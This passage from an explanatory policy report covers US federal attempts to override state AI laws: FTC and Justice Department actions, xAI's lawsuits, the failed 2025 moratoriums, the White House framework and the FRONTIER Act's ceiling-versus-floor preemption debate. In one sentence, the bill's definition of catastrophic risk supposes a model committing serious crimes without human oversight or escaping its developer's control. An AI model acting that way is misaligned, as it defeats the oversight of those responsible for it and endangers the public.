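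Past court decisions support these doubts. In 1990 a federal appeals court threw out a trade commission rule against state restrictions on optometrists, because Congress had not clearly given the commission power over states acting as governments. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a drug's label preempted certain state lawsuits, and it let a patient's suit stand. The trade commission's position is weaker in one respect, because it has no program for approving AI models, whereas the drug agency had approved the label in question.

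A policy statement also has less legal force than a regulation. It describes how the commission plans to use its powers, but it doesn't bind courts or invalidate any Colorado law. A judge could rule on the theory only after the commission brought a case against a company, or a company raised the argument when Colorado tried to enforce its law.

Even so, the statement could affect how companies behave. The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the commission would consider customers deceived by a company's undisclosed goal even if that goal was to comply with antidiscrimination law. A cautious company might add disclosures or do less to reduce bias without waiting for a court to rule.

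The public comment period closed on July 31. Nearly four months later, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed.

### xAI's case against Minnesota

xAI also sued Minnesota in 2026, but this case has nothing to do with preemption. The state had banned AI "nudification" technology, which can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. A company faces a penalty of $500,000 for each violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on a website that tracks lawsuits over state AI laws.

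xAI argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and covers too much lawful expression. It sued on July 27 and two days later asked the court to block the law, which was due to take effect on August 1. The judge refused on July 31, noting that the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed.

On September 4 the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped Minnesota from enforcing the ban against xAI while the case continued. He again cited the company's delay, found that it would not suffer irreparable harm, and concluded that the public interest weighed "steeply" in the state's favor. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech argument. xAI appealed the same day, and the appeal appears to be undecided.

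The defeat therefore gives little indication of whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional, and none of whether the federal government can override state AI laws. xAI didn't need an executive order or the Justice Department's help to protect its own claimed rights.

If xAI won on free speech grounds, Congress could not impose a ban identical to Minnesota's, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If a federal law preempted Minnesota's ban instead, Congress could still impose the same ban nationwide. Preemption would therefore satisfy a company that mainly wants a single national rule, but a company that wants no rule at all would prefer to win on free speech.

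xAI's two lawsuits also show that the administration doesn't necessarily join a company's fight against a state AI law. The Justice Department intervened in Colorado, but AI Challenge Watch lists Minnesota as a private challenge. Trump may have little interest in defending nudification tools, since in 2025 he signed a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

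### The Justice Department's new task force

On November 5, 2026, the day before Trump's pledge to the states, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has a very different purpose from the AI Litigation Task Force. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new group will target foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. It will also coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

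The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force sues to stop states from enforcing laws their legislatures passed. The department can prosecute AI fraud without overriding any state law. If someone clones a grandmother's voice to steal her savings, federal prosecutors can charge the thief under ordinary fraud statutes, and the state can usually bring its own charges.

The new task force will absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, according to an internal memo of October 13 from Attorney General Todd Blanche. The news site Nextgov obtained the memo, and Stanciuc describes it. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward will lead the combined group with another senior official, Stephen Weiss. The January memo had already made the associate attorney general vice chair of the litigation task force.

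So far the new group's public work has been about misuse. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for prosecutors on judging how well companies that develop, deploy or use AI prevent misconduct. The records a company keeps and the tests it runs to comply with a state AI law may also help it if federal prosecutors investigate.

The merger could weaken the campaign against state AI laws if the same lawyers now have to spend most of their time on fraud, or strengthen it by giving it more staff and senior attention. The department has not disclosed the new task force's budget or staff size.

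## Federal attempts to override state AI laws through Congress

Congress could override state AI laws with a single statute, because a valid federal law can specify which state laws it displaces. The Justice Department and the trade commission have struggled to override them without such a statute. Republicans tried and failed twice in 2025 to pass one. The leading bill in early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would displace only a narrow group of state laws, and its main Democratic sponsor now wants the stricter ones to remain in force.

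### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules. The bill put almost nothing in their place. Companies would still have had to obey general laws, such as those against fraud, but states could have enforced almost no rules written specifically for AI. According to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort and argued that state regulation would hold back the market.

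Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, but every provision must affect federal spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money, an idea Trump revived in Executive Order 14365.

Many state officials in both parties objected. According to Quinlan, they included state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, who called the proposal "reckless". Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

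The margin overstates senators' opposition to overriding state AI laws. A compromise on a five-year moratorium had just collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was sure to lose. Some of the 99 would have supported a different override bill.

House Republicans tried again that November, when Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill, which Congress often loads with unrelated measures. Trump supported him on Truth Social, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that China would otherwise catch up. Jonathan Walter, who advises a civil rights coalition on technology, told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defense. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill".

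This attempt also failed after objections from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Trump signed his executive order that December, telling his advisers to draft their own bill.

### What the administration would leave to the states

Under section 8 of Trump's order, published by the Federal Register, his advisers' draft could not override lawful state AI laws on child safety, on a state government's own use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The infrastructure exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms".

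The White House published the advisers' proposal on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations for Congress without the text of a bill. The advisers asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to leave alone state zoning laws and states' authority over "the placement of AI infrastructure". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called this exception arguably the framework's most notable because of local resistance to data centers.

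If Congress enacted the framework exactly as written, Alhambra, California, and the Ohio towns could keep their bans on data centers. New York's freeze would probably survive too, because the framework is aimed at state AI laws, and a rule that stops a large building regardless of what its computers do is not obviously one. The order's wording, which covers data center infrastructure in general, also favors New York. A company's lawyer could still argue that a statewide freeze has little to do with "placement" because it decides whether anyone may build rather than where.

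Trump's preemption plan would therefore not stop states from rejecting data centers. He has called leaders who do so foolish, but he has not asked Congress to take that decision away from them.

The exception for permitting reforms could weaken this protection somewhat. Suppose Congress let companies start building any large industrial project if a state took more than a year to decide on its permits. Because the law would cover steel mills and car factories as well as data centers, it would count as generally applicable. A state could still reject a data center, but it would have to do so within a year.

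Some state rules would be hard to classify. A state might approve a data center only if the owner promised not to use it to train models above a certain size. That looks like a condition on a building, but its purpose is to control how companies develop AI, which the White House wants to stop states from regulating. Unless Congress wrote the exception carefully, judges would have to decide such cases one by one.

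The framework would bar states from three other kinds of regulation. They could not regulate AI development, which the advisers consider an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They could not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. For example, a landlord may check tenants' references by hand, so a state could not make it unreasonably hard to check them with AI. And they could not penalize a developer because someone else broke the law with its model, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters.

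In return, the advisers would have Congress set some rules itself. AI services likely to attract children would have to check users' ages and reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also ensure that new data centers do not raise household electricity bills, as companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But the advisers opposed any new federal body with power to write AI rules.

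### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The compromise bill that has advanced furthest comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use a model after its release.

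The draft's category of "development" is broad. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It also said the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most powerful models, replacing them with federal rules that state attorneys general could help enforce. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argued that with several enforcers, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

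Industry, civil society and labor groups criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were divided between compromise and much broader regulation, and that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within a week. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced models, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

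Obernolte and Trahan responded on July 23 with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

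A developer's duties would depend on its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) calculations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a federally licensed outside organization to keep checking whether their safeguards were good enough.

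Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence and for 90 days after a full written finding. The secretary could renew the 90-day suspension only with a new finding.

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The ban would cover only obligations concerning the catastrophic risks of the most powerful models. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own governments' AI. The bill doesn't list zoning among these exceptions, but zoning would be unaffected because none of the three areas involves buildings.

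The word "new" could mean only state duties adopted after the federal law, or any state duty that adds to the federal ones. The sponsors seem to intend the second meaning, because Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which already exist. Even under that reading, parts of those laws would survive, such as California's protections for employees who report dangers, which fall outside the three areas.

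The table compares how the proposals would probably treat four kinds of state rule.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | March 2026 framework | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centers | Probably stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Duty on employers to check hiring software for bias | Blocked for ten years | Blocked if unduly burdensome | Stands | Stands |
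| Duty on developers to summarize their training data | Blocked for ten years | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Probably stands |
| Outside audits of catastrophic risk | Blocked for ten years | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Blocked |

The narrower bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, now supports it, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, had concerns about the draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. AVERI has an interest in a law that requires audits, but Purser also praised the narrower preemption, which matches the change in the bill's text.

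### A stricter state audit, under a ceiling and under a floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a federal ceiling in the three areas, so states could not demand more than Congress did. On November 19 Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption" instead, Broadband Breakfast reports. States could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. The federal minimum wage works the same way. Most employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour even where a state sets a lower minimum, and many states require more.

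Suppose a developer has $100 million in revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. The FRONTIER Act would require one independent audit a year to check whether the company follows its own safety plan. A state where the company sells its model requires two a year. Each audit costs $1 million, a figure invented for this example.

Under a ceiling, the state can't enforce its rule. The company pays for one audit, and if the state sues over the missing second one, a judge should dismiss the case because Congress has expressly barred the requirement. The state's attorney general could still sue if the company skipped the federal audit.

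Under a federal floor, the company must do two audits and pay $2 million if one of the audits also satisfies the federal rule. People in other states also benefit, because the auditors examine the safety plan for a model the company sells everywhere.

If ten states each required two audits by the state's own auditor, the company would need 20 audits, costing $20 million, or about 3% of the roughly $670 million it spends on AI development each year. The duplication would be wasteful but would not ruin the company, and a start-up with ten employees would not need any of these federal audits. The administration's argument about small companies is therefore weaker for this group of laws than for AI laws in general, unless states apply their audit rules to much smaller developers.

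| State audit rule | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | One audit a year | One audit a year |
| One every two years | One audit a year | One audit a year |
| Two a year | One audit a year | Two audits a year |
| Two a year, by the company's own staff | One independent audit a year | Depends on how the rules are compared |

The last row shows the main difficulty with a floor. The state's audits are more frequent than the federal one but less independent, so someone has to decide whether they protect people better. If a judge compared the rules point by point, the company might need two independent audits a year, a combination neither Congress nor the state chose. If the judge compared the laws as a whole, the result would depend on how the judge weighed frequency against independence.

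A stricter rule can also be less safe. The FRONTIER Act would let companies remove details from published reports to protect cybersecurity and national security. A state that required companies to publish audits in full would be stricter, but the audits might show hackers where a company's defenses are weak. Congress could reduce these disputes by defining "more protective" and naming an official to apply the definition, but companies and states would probably still challenge the official's decisions.

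A ceiling avoids most of these arguments and gives a company one set of rules, but it relies on Congress to keep those rules up to date. If annual audits were bad at catching a new danger, no state could require a stricter audit until Congress or the responsible federal official acted. The June draft's three-year limit was one way to manage that risk, because state powers would have returned automatically if Congress did nothing. The summary of the July bill mentions no such limit.

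### What each side wants from a federal law

For AI companies, the main benefit of accepting new federal duties is a ceiling on state rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in The New York Times that June and argued for a federal transparency standard instead. A floor would give companies federal duties without much relief from state ones, so companies that mainly want a single rulebook would have little reason to support it.

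The White House also wants a federal ceiling on state AI rules, one that covers much more than the FRONTIER Act's. Both its framework and the bill would leave alone general laws, protections for children and state purchasing, but they differ over who should make the rules. The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce the power to write regulations and license auditors. Supporters could say that the under secretary would be an official in an existing department, not the new rulemaking body that Trump's advisers oppose, but the powers would be new.

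Trump may have become more open to safety rules since March. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the administration after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models before release. These reviews are a much weaker measure than fines of $1 million a day.

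Republican governors have not always sided with the president. Sanders, who led the 2025 letter against the moratorium, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge a year later. Ron DeSantis of Florida, who did not sign the pledge, also opposed the attempt to use the 2025 defense bill to override state AI laws. Governors like Sanders can want data centers and also want to keep their states' power over AI products, especially those that children use. The March framework partly addresses that concern by protecting general child safety laws.

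Gavin Newsom of California has been the most prominent Democratic opponent. His spokesperson Marissa Saldivar said of the March framework that Trump was "trying to gut laws in California that keep our residents safe", the Daily Herald reported. A federal override would affect California more than most states because it passed several of the laws at issue. Newsom objects to Washington making the choice, but he doesn't support every state rule and has vetoed some AI bills.

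Attorneys general of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have taken cases away from them. The FRONTIER Act would, in exchange for any lost cases, let those who opt in receive companies' audit reports and sue for the federal penalties. An attorney general in a state with no AI safety law would gain power under the bill, while one in California or New York might lose some.

Many AI safety groups fear that Congress will override state laws without an adequate replacement. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft takes the current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national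 standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The July bill and Trahan's November proposal respond to much of this criticism, but the privacy group EPIC may be harder to satisfy. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The publication also asked whether the group would accept any test for stricter state laws.

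### The new Congress and the veto

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January, and Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it.

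The annual defense bill gives Republicans one more chance to act while they control both houses. On December 3 lawmakers were still weighing whether to include stricter controls on AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun. The bill does not appear to include a clause overriding state AI laws. Republicans would need some Democratic votes in the Senate to pass one, and Democrats have little reason to give up state laws a month before they take over.

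From January, the 56 senators in the Democratic caucus will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Even if all Democrats voted together, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House to override a veto. A bill might therefore pass if only Trump opposed it, but would fail if nearly all Republicans did.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to write modest rules. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors light regulation. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Andy Jung (2026) of TechFreedom argued in June that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with Republicans in control, and the need for one is greater now.

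A possible deal would give Trump a ceiling on state rules in a few areas and Democrats enforceable safety duties, as in the July bill. Trahan's floor would be easier for Democrats to support but would give Trump less of what he wants, because states could keep adding requirements. Congress could also combine the two, perhaps by letting states demand extra audits but making them accept a common report, which would remove most of the duplicated cost in the example.

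If the two sides can't agree, state AI laws stay in force. Trump's position is therefore weaker than his veto suggests, because he can use it to block new federal rules but not to remove state ones. Democrats who mainly want to protect state laws can wait. Those who want every large developer to face the same safety duties lose more from a stalemate, although laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover many of the same companies.

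Most forecasts allow for several of these outcomes. WilmerHale expects a sharp increase in state and federal legislation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A standard like the FRONTIER Act would leave most state AI laws in place, even with its original ceiling.

Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as next year's defense bill, which he would have to sign or veto as a whole. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him with many Republican votes, but the new Democratic majorities could count on similar support only if the AI rules were also popular with Republicans.

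Congress could help the states more narrowly through its control of spending. Since 2014 it has used annual spending bills to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws. It could likewise bar the department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump could veto that bill as well, but he would risk a partial government shutdown to protect a campaign that has not yet produced a ruling against a state.
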